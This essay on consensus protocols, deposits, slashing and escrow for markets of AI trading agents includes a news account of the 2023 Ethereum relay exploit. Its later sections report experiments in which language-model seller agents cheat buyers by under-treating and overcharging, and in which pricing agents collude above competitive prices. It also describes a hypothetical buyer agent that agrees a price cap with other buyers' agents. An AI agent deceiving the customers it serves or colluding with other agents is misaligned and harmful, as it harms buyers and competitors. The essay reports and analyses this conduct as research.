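- If the leader sends its commit vote to both of them, they enter A. Record-keeper 4 can later copy the record from one of them, along with three signed statements that the copy is correct. PBFT produces such statements at regular intervals, for example every 100 requests.
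- If it sends its commit vote to neither, nobody enters a sale.
- If it sends its commit vote only to record-keeper 2, that record-keeper enters A while the other two honest ones are still waiting.

The leader can also block the sale earlier by splitting the prepare votes. It proposes A to record-keeper 2, proposes B to record-keeper 3 and sends nothing to record-keeper 4. Each buyer now has two votes, counting the leader's, and neither can reach three. The record stays consistent, but sales stop until the others replace the leader.

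### Replacing the leader without losing a sale

A buyer's agent that gets no answer sends its request to all the record-keepers. Each one starts a timer when it receives a request it has not yet carried out. If the timer expires, the record-keeper stops voting under record-keeper 1 and sends a signed message calling for record-keeper 2 to take over. The message includes, as evidence, the proposal and votes for every recent request that reached three prepare votes.

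Record-keeper 2 becomes leader once it has three of these messages, including its own. For each number, if the messages contain evidence of a request, it must propose that request again. If they contain evidence of different requests from different leaders' terms, it uses the one from the most recent term. It fills any gaps in the numbering with requests that do nothing. It also forwards the messages it relied on, so the others can repeat the calculation and reject a new leader that left something out.

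After the split vote, no request has three prepare votes, so record-keeper 2 can give number 57 to either buyer. The situation is more dangerous if record-keeper 2 has entered A and the others have not. Record-keepers 2 and 3 both hold the evidence for A, and any three of the four messages include at least one of theirs, so the new leader has to propose A again. Record-keeper 1 can leave evidence out of its message, but it can't invent evidence for B without other record-keepers' signatures.

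One faulty record-keeper can't remove a working leader by asking for a replacement. A record-keeper whose own timer is still running joins the request only after two others have made it, since at least one of those two must be honest. If the new leader also makes no progress, the record-keepers move on to the next, doubling the wait each time. The timeout eventually exceeds the real message delay, provided delays don't keep growing just as fast. At most f leaders in a row can be faulty, because the role passes to each record-keeper in turn.

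A leader that proposes each request just before the timers expire never triggers a replacement, however much it slows the market. The 1999 figures do not cover leader replacement because the tested software did not yet implement it.

### Tendermint changes leaders after every block

Tendermint adapts this idea for blockchains, including those of the trading platforms dYdX and Osmosis. *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (2017) identifies continuous leader rotation as Tendermint's biggest difference from PBFT. A new leader proposes each block of transactions, so replacing a leader needs no separate procedure.

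The two rounds of votes remain, now called prevote and precommit. A record-keeper that sees prevotes for a block from more than two thirds of the voting power precommits to that block and locks on it. In later attempts it prevotes only for that block, unless it sees the same level of support for another block from an attempt at least as recent as its lock. As in the protocols of Dwork and colleagues, these locks keep later attempts from selling the camera to B once A has bought it. To keep locks from blocking progress, each new leader reproposes the latest block it saw pass the two-thirds threshold in prevotes.

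Record-keepers pass votes from neighbour to neighbour, so they don't all need direct connections. The drawback is that after a failed attempt, they have to wait for a timeout to expire before the next leader starts. By default, they also wait a second after every block to collect late votes.

*SoK*, a survey of Tendermint research (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), reports tests of an older version of the protocol on machines in 16 regions of the world. Throughput fell only from 535 to 438 transactions a second when the number of record-keepers rose from 16 to 128, and a block took about 2.5 seconds with 128. When 42 of the 128 (just under a third) crashed, throughput fell to 164 transactions a second, because each crashed record-keeper's turn as leader ended in a timeout. Tendermint's leader schedule is public, so an attacker can knock each leader offline just before its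 turn. Operators defend against this by placing record-keepers behind several relay machines.

### HotStuff sends the votes through the leader

In PBFT and Tendermint, every vote has to reach every record-keeper. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) has record-keepers send their votes only to the leader, which combines them into one certificate and sends that to everyone. By my count this takes more steps, so it would be an odd way to save messages in a small market.

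 With four record-keepers, a decision takes 24 messages, exactly as many as in PBFT. With 100 it takes 792 instead of 19,800.

HotStuff also adds a third round of votes to handle locks the new leader doesn't know about. Suppose record-keeper 3 has locked on A, but its message to the new leader is late. The leader proposes B, and record-keeper 3 refuses to vote for it. If the faulty record-keeper stays silent, B can't get three votes. In PBFT, the leader sends everyone the three signed messages it relied on, which entitles record-keeper 3 to give up its lock. Tendermint makes leaders wait long enough to hear from every honest record-keeper. In HotStuff, nobody locks on a certificate until three record-keepers have confirmed that they hold it. At least two of the three are honest, so a new leader that hears from any three record-keepers learns of the certificate without waiting any longer.

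Because of the extra round and the detour through the leader, a HotStuff decision takes seven message delays from the proposal, compared with three in PBFT. Later protocols have tried to reduce this delay. *Fast-HotStuff* (Jalalzai, Niu and colleagues, 2020) returns to two rounds. *HotStuff-1* (Kang, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) sends traders an early confirmation after one phase. It also lets a leader make as many decisions as it can during its turn, so that a leader gains less by stalling.

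### Protocols in which everyone proposes

A single leader has to send every block to everyone, and *The Carnot Bound* (2026) describes the leader's outgoing bandwidth as a natural bottleneck. In Mysticeti, the protocol of the Sui blockchain, every record-keeper publishes a signed block in every round. Each block refers to blocks from at least 2f + 1 record-keepers in the previous round, and these references serve as votes.

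Suppose there are four record-keepers, and record-keeper 1's block in round 10 contains A's purchase. Three round-11 blocks that refer to this block act as the prepare votes. A round-12 block that refers to all three acts as a commit vote, and three commit votes make the purchase final. If record-keeper 1 publishes two conflicting blocks in round 10, at most one can get the support of three record-keepers. If it publishes nothing in round 10, the others can skip it once there are three round-11 blocks that don't refer to a block from it. The record-keepers still use a timeout for one designated block per round to guarantee progress.

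*Mysticeti* (Babel, Chursin and colleagues, 2023) compares the protocol of that name with a variant of HotStuff on ten record-keepers, three of which had crashed. The HotStuff variant fell to a few hundred transactions a second and took more than 15 seconds to finalise each one. Mysticeti handled about 70,000 transactions a second and finalised each in under a second. When Sui, with 106 independent record-keepers, switched to Mysticeti from an older protocol of the same family, its median delay fell from 1.9 seconds to about 0.4.

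Three message delays are the minimum for a protocol with n = 3f + 1 record-keepers. Finishing in two requires at least 5f − 1, so surviving two faults takes nine record-keepers instead of seven. *Hydrozoan* (Yu, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino, 2026) reduces the number needed by counting crashes separately from Byzantine faults. Its protocol uses n = 3f + c + 2p + 1 record-keepers to survive f Byzantine faults and c crashes. It finishes in two delays if no more than p record-keepers are faulty or slow, and in three otherwise.

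With 50 record-keepers and 100,000 transactions a second, Hydrozoan took 296 milliseconds and Mysticeti took 377. Hydrozoan gave up some fault tolerance for this speed. One of its fast configurations tolerates six Byzantine faults and six crashes, while Mysticeti tolerates 16 Byzantine faults with the same number of machines.

The distance between machines can affect speed more than the number of rounds does. Yu and colleagues ran ten record-keepers, with one in Tokyo and the rest closer together. After two of the nearby machines crashed, Hydrozoan's fast path needed Tokyo's vote and took 409 milliseconds, while Mysticeti's three rounds still needed only the nearby machines and took 289. *Adaptive Switching Between Leader-Based and Leaderless BFT Protocols* (2026) presents a system that changes protocol as network delays change, without interrupting the service.

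| Protocol | Who proposes | Delays from proposal to decision | Signatures or codes to process, as n grows | A measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | One leader until the others suspect it | 3 | n², or n³ when a leader fails | 3.35 ms per empty request, 4 record-keepers, local network |
| Tendermint | A new leader for each block | 3, plus waiting times | n² | 438 transactions a second, 2.5 s per block, 128 record-keepers |
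| HotStuff | One leader, easily replaced | 7 | n | Over 15 s with 3 of 10 record-keepers crashed |
| Mysticeti | Everyone | 3 | n² per round, shared among n blocks | 377 ms at 100,000 transactions a second, 50 record-keepers |
| Hydrozoan | Everyone | 2 or 3 | n² per round, shared among n blocks | 296 ms in the same test as Mysticeti |

Only the last two results are directly comparable, because the others come from different machines, networks and decades. The tests also involve healthy or crashed machines, not ones that send false messages. Yu and colleagues call measuring performance under real Byzantine behaviour an open problem, and they simulated only one kind, a leader that equivocates.

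Protection against liars therefore depends on proofs, and published proofs can be wrong. Other researchers found a safety violation in Zyzzyva, a fast successor to PBFT, years after its publication, and an early description of Tendermint had a flaw that could stop it from making progress. Danezis, Kokoris-Kogias and Sonnino (2026), in *Dugong*, express eight existing Mysticeti-style protocols as settings of a single protocol. They checked its safety and liveness by computer, and found and repaired gaps in published proofs. A market's designers have good reason to prefer a protocol with a machine-checked proof, although the software that implements the protocol can still have bugs.

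### Proving who lied

If more than f record-keepers are faulty, the market may sell the camera twice. Signed votes can then identify the culprits. Suppose record-keepers 1 and 2 are faulty. A holds a certificate signed by record-keepers 1, 2 and 3, and B holds one signed by 1, 2 and 4. Both certificates are for number 57 under the same leader. Record-keepers 1 and 2 signed both, which no honest record-keeper would do. Anyone with the two certificates can check this, including a court or a trader who took no part in the vote.

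The proof is harder to find when the two sales happened under different leaders. Suppose record-keepers 1, 2 and 3 sign commit votes for A. While the leader is being replaced, record-keepers 1 and 2 leave A out of their signed messages, and record-keeper 4, which is honest, has nothing to report. The new leader then sells the camera to B. No record-keeper has signed two votes under one leader, but the commit votes that record-keepers 1 and 2 signed for A contradict their later messages. The new leader had to forward those messages, so one honest record-keeper that kept them can supply the missing evidence.

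Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, proved that two conflicting decisions in PBFT always expose at least f + 1 of the 3f + 1 record-keepers, which is more than a third, if no more than 2f are faulty. Beyond 2f, it can't guarantee to expose anyone. The result also depends on details that make no difference to the protocol while it works:

- PBFT must use signatures for all its votes. Castro and Liskov replaced most of them with message authentication codes, which were about a thousand times faster to compute. Such a code uses a secret that the sender and recipient share, so the recipient could have produced it too, and it proves nothing to a third party.
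- HotStuff exposes f + 1 culprits if each vote states which earlier certificate it relies on. Without that information, it may expose only one.
- Certificates have to show who signed them. Some methods of combining signatures hide this to save space.
- Protocols that need only 2f + 1 record-keepers, because they assume that messages arrive on time, can never guarantee to expose more than one.

Tendermint exposes record-keepers that sign conflicting votes in the same attempt. But a locked record-keeper can also help sell the camera again by voting against its lock without justification in a later attempt. Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi call this amnesia and note that the signed votes alone don't prove it, so Tendermint doesn't punish it.

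Some misconduct, such as staying silent or putting a friend's order first, leaves no proof under any of these protocols. Where proof exists, it can justify confiscating a deposit, but the second buyer still doesn't receive a camera.

### What an operator sees

Each of these failures leaves a different pattern in a market's logs. Blockchain operators call a block's position in the record its height, so a "stalled height" means the record has stopped growing.

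| Sign | Likely causes | How to narrow them down |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated leader changes | A faulty leader, or timeouts shorter than the real message delays | More than f changes in a row can't be due to faulty leaders alone if the market is within its limit, so check the network and the timeouts |
| Stalled height | Too few record-keepers in contact with each other, or a software fault | See whose votes are missing, and whether they share a program, a provider or a region |
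| Two conflicting votes from one record-keeper | Equivocation, or a backup machine running with the same key by mistake | Ask the owner for both machines' logs; the record is still safe if no more than f record-keepers are faulty |
| Two conflicting certificates | More than f faulty record-keepers, stolen keys or a shared software fault | Slow messages can't cause this, so list everyone who signed both certificates |
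| Growing delay | Crashed leaders, a quorum that now depends on a distant machine, or a leader that stalls on purpose | See whether the delay returns at the same leader's turn or began when a nearby machine crashed |

Conflicting certificates are the most serious sign and probably the rarest. Yu and colleagues report that bugs have halted Sui five times, while nobody has publicly recorded an equivocation there in 1,230 epochs of about a day each. That record may be incomplete, because an equivocation that the protocol tolerates does no visible damage, whereas everyone notices a halt.

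## Making it costly to cheat

Fault limits such as n ≥ 3f + 1 divide participants into honest ones, which follow the protocol, and faulty ones, which may do anything. Many firms in a market are neither, because they follow the protocol only while it is profitable. Suppose checking a sale costs a record-keeper one cent. With a million sales a year, a firm saves $10,000 by signing whatever the others sign, and nobody notices as long as the others still check. If all seven record-keepers make the same calculation, nobody checks. A designer who assumes all the firms are honest will miss this danger, but can't treat them all as Byzantine either, because the protocol needs some honest participants.

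In *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) proposed a model that includes Byzantine participants, altruistic ones, which follow the protocol even against their own interest, and rational ones, which deviate whenever they gain by it. Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service whose members store one another's files, and designed it so that rational members do best by following the protocol. For example, where a member can choose between messages, sending the correct one should take no more resources than sending the others. This approach works only if the designer knows what the participants want. A firm that would pay to ruin a rival's market still has to count as Byzantine.

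### Equilibria that withstand coalitions

In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing its strategy alone. That leaves out deals between participants, and it assumes that nobody is faulty. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, defined a stronger equilibrium with two numbers, k for rational participants that may conspire and t for faulty ones. A set of strategies is (k, t)-robust if it meets two conditions:

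- Whatever up to t participants do, nobody else ends up worse off than if everyone had followed the strategies (immunity).
- Whatever those t participants do, no coalition of up to k others can deviate so that all its members gain (resilience). In the strong version, not even one member can gain.

Let σ be the prescribed strategies, τ any others, and uᵢ the payoff of participant i. Immunity requires uᵢ(τ_T, σ_rest) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every group T of up to t participants and every i outside it. Strong resilience requires uᵢ(σ_C, τ_T, σ_rest) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, τ_T, σ_rest) for every member i of every coalition C of up to k. The strong version is the relevant one where participants can pay each other, because a member that gains can compensate the others.

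In the market with four record-keepers and a quorum of three, a double sale needs two certificates, and at least two record-keepers have to sign both. If the double sale brings the double signers $900 in total and carries no penalty, one record-keeper gains nothing by signing both alone, so following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. But two that conspire gain $450 each, so following the protocol is not (2, 0)-robust. It is not (1, 1)-robust either, because a rational record-keeper can collect the $900 if a faulty one signs everything. With seven record-keepers and a quorum of five, a double sale takes three double signers, so following the protocol withstands any mix of conspirators and faulty record-keepers totaling two.

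An arrangement can be resilient to coalitions without being immune to faults. Suppose five buyers' agents pool their orders, and the seller charges $300 per camera if all five confirm and $400 otherwise. No coalition can get a better price than $300, but if one agent crashes, each of the others pays $100 more. If the seller instead offers the $300 price for any four confirmations, one crash doesn't raise the price.

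Abraham and colleagues also proved that if a trusted go-between could bring about a (k, t)-robust outcome, the participants can reach it by exchanging messages among themselves, as long as n > 3(k + t). This condition resembles 3f + 1, but it counts possible conspirators as well as faults.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit makes a conspiracy less profitable, in addition to the difficulty that extra record-keepers add to assembling one. Suppose a seller's agent can gain $900 by cheating, and the market has a 90% chance of catching it and confiscating its principal's deposit of D dollars. If the agent keeps the $900 even when caught, its expected profit is 900 − 0.9D, so cheating loses money on average only if the deposit exceeds $1,000. If the market also recovers the $900 whenever it catches the agent, the expected profit is 0.1 × 900 − 0.9D, and any deposit over $100 is enough.

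If an agent gains G by cheating, is caught with probability p, and keeps the gain even if caught, its deposit must exceed G/p for cheating to lose money on average. If the gain is recovered when the agent is caught, the deposit need only exceed G(1 − p)/p.

| Chance of catching the cheat | Deposit for a $900 gain, without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 50% | $1,800 | $900 |
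| 10% | $9,000 | $8,100 |

Recovering the gains from cheating helps a great deal when the market catches most cheats, but very little when it catches few. Holding the buyer's payment until the goods arrive is one way to keep those gains recoverable.

The deposit also has to cover everything a seller can gain by cheating before anyone catches it. An agent that sells ten cameras in one afternoon and ships none gains $9,000, so a market that requires only a $1,000 deposit would have to limit the agent to one open sale at a time. But large deposits are expensive for honest sellers. With interest at 5% a year and a 1% yearly chance of losing the deposit through a software error, a $1,000 deposit costs its owner about $60 a year and a $9,000 deposit about $540. Small sellers may leave the market at that price, so improving detection is often better than raising the deposit.

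### Bribes and gains outside the market

The calculation fails if the designer doesn't know how much a trader could gain by cheating. A trader may have placed a bet elsewhere that pays $50,000 if the market's own token falls in price. A public double sale of a $400 camera could then be worth $50,000 to that trader. With a 90% chance of detection, the deposit would have to exceed about $55,600, because the market's operator can't recover winnings from a bet it doesn't know about.

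Bribery is a problem because the person who gains from cheating need not own a record-keeper or a deposit. Suppose a market has 100 record-keepers, 34 of which have to sign both certificates for a double sale. Each holds $10,000 worth of the market's token, which would become worthless after the double sale. A record-keeper that sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that its own signature will decide the outcome expects to lose just $10 by selling that signature. Bribes totalling a little over $340 could then destroy $1 million of tokens.

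The collapse hits every holder whether or not it took a bribe, but only those who sign receive one. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) explain this argument, made by Deb and colleagues, in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. Slashing automatically confiscates a deposit when someone proves misconduct, so each signer loses its own $10,000. The bribes would then have to total at least $340,000, which someone who gains more than that can still afford.

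An attacker can also acquire the voting power directly. In earlier work, Budish showed that this is cheap if the attacker isn't penalized afterwards. Record-keepers keep joining until their costs match their rewards, so their combined earnings per block roughly equal the cost of holding all their equipment or tokens for that time. If they earn $1,000 a block, an attacker who needs to match all their resources for 20 blocks pays about $20,000. The attacker pays only for the time the attack takes, because they still have the resources afterwards, which may be worth billions.

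### When slashing can work

Bitcoin's designer, Satoshi Nakamoto, expected attackers to hold back to protect the value of their own coins. Budish and colleagues call the evidence that attacks cause price collapses weak, and a collapse would harm honest holders as much as the attacker. They therefore ask when a protocol can guarantee that anyone who splits the record loses money while honest participants lose nothing. The answer depends on the attacker's share of the deposits or computing power.

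| Conditions | Attacker's share | Is targeted punishment possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit on message delays, but honest participants may be offline | One half or more | No |
| No known limit on message delays, honest participants always online | One third or more | No |
| Known limit on message delays, honest participants always online | Less than two thirds | Yes |

In the first two rows, an attacker large enough to split the record is also large enough to escape punishment. Protocols exist that keep the record consistent against any smaller attacker, so there would be no successful attack to punish.

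Two groups with equal resources illustrate the first row. One is malicious and silently builds its own version of the record, as if it had never heard from the other, then publishes everything later. A participant who comes online then sees two complete histories and can't tell which group lied, so any rule that punished the liars would sometimes punish the honest group.

The second result starts from the scenario that makes n ≥ 3f + 1 necessary under partial synchrony. A malicious third of the participants leads the two honest thirds to confirm different sales. Slow messages may keep the honest groups from comparing records for a very long time, and the attackers can sell their holdings in the meantime.

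In the third case, Budish and colleagues constructed a protocol that works. It adds a third round of votes to Tendermint, so that proof of guilt spreads promptly, and then uses a version of the Dolev-Strong protocol to agree on who loses a deposit. It assumes a short time limit, of milliseconds or seconds, for normal operation, and a long one, perhaps days or weeks, for honest participants to reach one another in an emergency, outside the network if necessary. A market can punish attackers who hold more than two thirds of the deposits if it accepts that a smaller share of record-keepers can stop sales by staying silent. For example, a market that only needs to keep running when attackers hold up to a fifth of the deposits can punish attackers who hold up to four fifths.

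Deposits must therefore stay locked for longer than it takes to discover an offence and agree on it. Ethereum makes record-keepers wait before they can withdraw their deposits, which Budish and colleagues' second result justifies. A seller's deposit should stay locked for as long as buyers have to report a problem. If buyers have 14 days to report an empty box, a deposit that the seller can withdraw after seven gives them no protection in the second week.

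### The brothers who took $25 million from trading bots

In April 2023 an Ethereum record-keeper equivocated, the protocol detected it and took part of its deposit, and its owners still came out about $25 million ahead. Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, two brothers who had graduated from MIT, had acquired 16 validators (Ethereum's record-keepers), according to ForkLog. Their targets were bots that carry out sandwich attacks. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case* and BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum* describe how they did it:

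1. The brothers posted eight transactions as bait, timed for when one of their validators was due to propose a block. Bots bought the same tokens, expecting the bait purchases to raise the price.
2. A relay offered the validator a finished block containing the bots' trades. A relay is an intermediary that hides a block's contents until the validator signs its header, a short summary, and so commits to publishing the block unchanged.
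3. The validator signed a header in which two important fields were set to zero, so the block could never be valid. The relay didn't check those fields and released the contents.
4. The validator signed a second block for the same slot. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with large sales of the tokens that the bots had just bought.

The network rejected the first block and accepted the second, which left the bots with nearly worthless tokens. The validator lost its place and about one ether for signing two blocks in one slot. That ether was then worth less than $2,000, and the gain was more than 12,000 times as large.

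Even a much harsher penalty would not have deterred the brothers. A validator's full deposit was 32 ether, so confiscating all 16 deposits would have cost them about $1 million, or 4% of what they took. Ethereum takes little from a validator that offends alone and up to the whole deposit when many offend together, because one equivocating validator can't split the record. These penalties protect the record reasonably well, but the brothers took the money from traders, and no deposit on Ethereum was meant to cover traders' losses. The relay could have prevented this attack with very little effort by checking the header before releasing the block.

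Prosecutors charged the brothers in 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to launder money. Protos' *Code is Law* also lists a charge of conspiracy to receive stolen property, which the other reports omit. According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, prosecutors argued in part that the brothers had falsely presented themselves as an honest validator. The defence called that claim nonsensical. The jury could not agree, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*.

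On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. Wire fraud requires a material false statement, one that could affect what its recipient does. She found that the prosecution had not proved one. Posting a transaction in the public queue did not promise anyone that it would end up in a block. The relay never checked the two zeroed fields, so they could not have influenced it. Protos quotes her calling Ethereum a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She did not rule on whether the conduct was moral, or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not invoked. There will be no retrial, according to 凤凰网's *麻省理工兄弟12秒取走2500万美元加密货币被判无罪，法官称欺诈指控须以撒谎为前提* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's report.

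DL News reports that at an earlier hearing, Clarke asked the defence about the slashing penalty. A protocol that confiscates a deposit for an act treats the act as an offence, but that did not make it fraud. A market's terms should therefore state what a signer promises, and to whom, if courts are meant to add to the market's own penalties. The ruling concerns one statute and one set of facts, so another court might treat a market with written terms differently.

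### Sellers of services that buyers can't judge

Slashing needs proof of cheating, such as two conflicting signatures. Many services, which economists call credence goods, leave no such proof because the buyer can't tell even afterwards whether it got what it needed. For example, a driver who pays for a new gearbox may never learn that the old one needed only a bolt.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 agents trade such a service. In each market, four sellers competed for four buyers. Each buyer had a small or a serious problem with equal probability and didn't know which. It earned 10 if a seller solved the problem and 1.6 if it stayed out of the market. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and solved both. Each seller announced two prices, diagnosed its customers,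 then chose which treatment to give and which price to charge. A seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a serious problem (under-treatment), by giving the expensive one for a small problem, or by charging the high price for the cheap treatment (overcharging).

Erlei and Meub gave the sellers one of four instructions, which either set no objective or told them to maximise their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximise the two parties' total payoff. They ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of instruction and market rules, and 15 markets of 16 rounds for each combination they tested over multiple rounds.

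In single rounds without any rules against cheating, buyers avoided every kind of seller except those that maximised total payoff. This was the right choice. Sellers without an objective charged up to 8 on average and always intended to cheat. If they solved only small problems, a buyer could expect to lose 3 (0.5 × 10 − 8). Under liability, sellers had to solve the buyer's problem, so they couldn't under-treat, and all the buyers returned. Self-interested sellers and those without an objective kept overcharging, but this only moved money from buyers to sellers.

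Over 16 rounds, sellers cut their prices and most buyers entered the market without any liability rule, but the cheating continued. The table compares the agents' rate of under-treatment with the rate among people who played the same game in an experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011).

| Sellers | Under-treatment, sellers anonymous | Under-treatment, sellers identifiable | Seller's profit per round, anonymous |
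|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% | 2.36 |
| Agents, no objective | 99.8% | 87% | 2.04 |
| Agents, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 1.31 |
| Agents, fairness | 2% | 5% | −0.01 |
| Agents, total payoff | 6% | 3% | −0.82 |

A one-sentence instruction did more to reduce cheating than reputation did, but the sellers who behaved well made no profit, which a business can't afford for long. Forcing sellers to charge for the treatment they actually gave also worked better on people than on agents. Under-treatment by human sellers fell to 53% when they were anonymous, while agents without an objective stayed at 100%. The buyers' agents contributed to the problem because they looked mostly at the price and rarely at which treatment earned the seller more. They also gathered around fewer sellers, so a seller with any customers had about three on average, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

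The income figures need more caution. With self-interested sellers, buyers earned $160 in total when sellers were anonymous and only $55 when buyers could recognise them, but much of this difference was probably due to luck in who had a small problem rather than harm from reputation. These sellers under-treated every serious problem in both settings, so they solved only the small ones. The reported prices and profits imply that roughly 70% of the buyers served had their problem solved when sellers were anonymous, and about half when sellers were recognisable. The rates of cheating don't depend in the same way on who had a small problem.

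### Whether a fine would change an agent's behaviour

The liability rule in this experiment restricted what sellers could do. No seller paid a fine, and Erlei and Meub did not test deposits. Their results give some reason to doubt that an agent would respond to a deposit as the formula assumes. The threat of losing a customer is a kind of penalty, but it barely affected self-interested sellers. They under-treated every serious problem whether or not buyers could recognise individual sellers, and their rate of overcharging fell only from 99% to 95% when buyers could. Sellers also misjudged simpler incentives, for example by setting prices that drove every buyer away. But customers rarely punished cheating, so a seller that ignored the threat may have been calculating correctly. The agents were also playing a game under a prompt that told them to stay in character, so a deployed shopping agent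 may behave differently.

A fine can still work even if the agent ignores it, because the principal pays. A company that has lost three deposits in a month has a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the model, and the experiment shows how much an instruction can change an agent's behavior. Without the fine, a company that profits from under-treatment has no reason to write "care about fairness" into the prompt. The deposit should therefore come from the principal's money and be large enough for the principal to notice. To test whether the agent itself responds, a designer could vary the deposit between $0 and $2,000 in a trial where the formula gives $1,000, and see whether cheating drops near $1,000.

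### Traders that act together

Sellers who collude on price leave no contradictory signatures and break no rule of the agreement protocol. They form a coalition of rational participants in Abraham and colleagues' sense, and each can gain if every seller joins. A market rule that withstands a coalition of two does not protect against four sellers who all prefer a high price.

Agents can collude without discussing it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let two simple programs learn by trial and error how to price competing products. The programs could see each other's past prices but had no other contact and no instruction to cooperate. On average they ended up earning about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competition. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. When the experimenters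 forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This punishment suggests that the programs had learned to sustain collusion rather than simply failed to learn how to compete.

Critics object that the learning took about 850,000 rounds on average. That is more than 2,000 years for a shop that changes its prices daily, or about 20 months for one that changes them every minute. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but a program trained against one rival might not coordinate with a different one. Demand in the experiment was also unusually stable.

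Language-model agents weaken the objection about time because they are trained before they enter the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pairs of pricing agents running on GPT-4 settled on prices above the competitive level, by an amount that varied with small changes in the wording of their instructions. But two sellers on the same model are an easy case for coordination. Erlei and Meub's four sellers also shared a model, and they mostly undercut one another. Buyers paid between 2.7 and 4.7 in most of those markets, compared with 5.2 to 5.8 in the human ones. Such agents can collude, but whether they do depends on the model, the instructions and the number of sellers.

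Some features of a sound market make collusion easier. Suppose each seller earns $20 a round at an agreed high price, $10 at the competitive price, and $35 in a round when it secretly undercuts the others. If its rivals notice after one round and retaliate by competing for five rounds, the undercutter gains $15 and loses $50, so the cartel holds. If the market publishes prices only after four rounds, the undercutter gains $60 before the retaliation starts, and the cartel is likely to break up unless rivals detect the undercutting sooner from their lost sales. The delay also makes honest buyers wait for those prices. Deposits can also help a cartel. Sellers could lock money in a contract that confiscates it from anyone who undercuts, and they could use the formula for deterring fraud to calculate how much to lock.

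Buyers can collude too. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. The company that deployed the agent could face an antitrust investigation and a separate dispute with its AI vendor over which of them should have prevented the agreement.

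## Making an exchange complete on both sides or not at all

A deposit can deter a seller from cheating, but it doesn't guarantee that the buyer receives the camera. If A's agent pays $400 first, the seller's agent may never ship, and if the seller ships first, A's agent may never pay. Whichever side goes first has to rely on the other's honesty, and two cautious agents may each wait for the other until the sale falls through.

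*Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) treats an exchange as fair if each party gets the other's item or neither gets anything, even when one of them deliberately breaks the protocol.

### Why two agents can't guarantee fairness by themselves

Suppose A's agent and the seller's agent want to exchange signatures on a contract. Each message gives something new only to the agent that receives it, so no single message can complete the exchange for both. At some point one agent has the signature it needs while the other is still waiting, and the first agent can stop there. Sending both signatures at the same moment doesn't help, because either agent can send nothing and still receive the other's message. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol* gives a similar proof and notes that the problem remains even with reliable communication.

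Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi pointed out the difficulty in 1980, and Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner argued in 1999 that fair exchange is impossible without a trusted third party. The result is related to the impossibility of consensus on an asynchronous network. But Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even on a synchronous network, where messages arrive within a time limit, fair exchange requires an identified participant that all the others trust in advance.

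Two agents can get close to fairness by releasing their signatures gradually. Suppose each signature is encrypted with a 128-bit key, and the agents take turns revealing one bit of their keys, with a proof that the bit is correct. If one stops when both have 60 bits left to learn, each can try every remaining possibility. But a machine that tries a trillion keys a second needs at most 13 days, while one that tries a billion needs up to 36 years. The method therefore works only between agents with similar computing power, and it takes many messages.

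### A third party that acts only in a dispute

The simplest trusted third party collects both items and then forwards them, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe for two strangers who want to reveal their identities simultaneously. Every exchange then depends on that party being available. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed an "optimistic" protocol that needs the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. In simplified form, such a protocol has four steps:

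1. A sends its signature, encrypted so that only the third party can open it, with a proof that the contents are valid.
2. The seller checks the proof and sends its own signature, encrypted in the same way.
3. A sends its signature unencrypted.
4. The seller does the same.

If the seller stops after step 3, A takes the seller's encrypted signature to the third party, which opens it. If A stops after step 2, the seller can do the same with A's signature, but must leave its own signature with the third party for A to collect. If A gets no answer to step 1, it can ask the third party to cancel, and the third party will then refuse to open A's signature. Either agent can therefore end the exchange fairly without the other's help.

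When both assets exist in the market's own record, the record-keepers can act as the third party in place of a single company by entering the two transfers as a single change. The exchange is then as safe as the record itself.

### Escrow for the camera

Record-keepers can transfer money but not a camera. With escrow, a third party holds the payment while the camera travels. The deadlines in this example are illustrative:

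| Step | What happens | Failure it prevents | If someone goes silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | The record-keepers hold the camera for A for ten minutes | The seller sells it to B while A is paying | If A doesn't pay, the camera goes back on sale |
| Lock | A's agent puts $400 in escrow, where neither side can withdraw it alone | The seller ships to a buyer who can't or won't pay | If the seller doesn't ship within two days, A gets a refund |
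| Deliver | The seller ships, and the courier records the delivery | The seller collects the money without shipping | If the parcel doesn't arrive within ten days, A gets a refund |
| Inspect | A has three days to examine the camera and object | The seller gets paid for a broken camera or an empty box | If A says nothing, that counts as acceptance |
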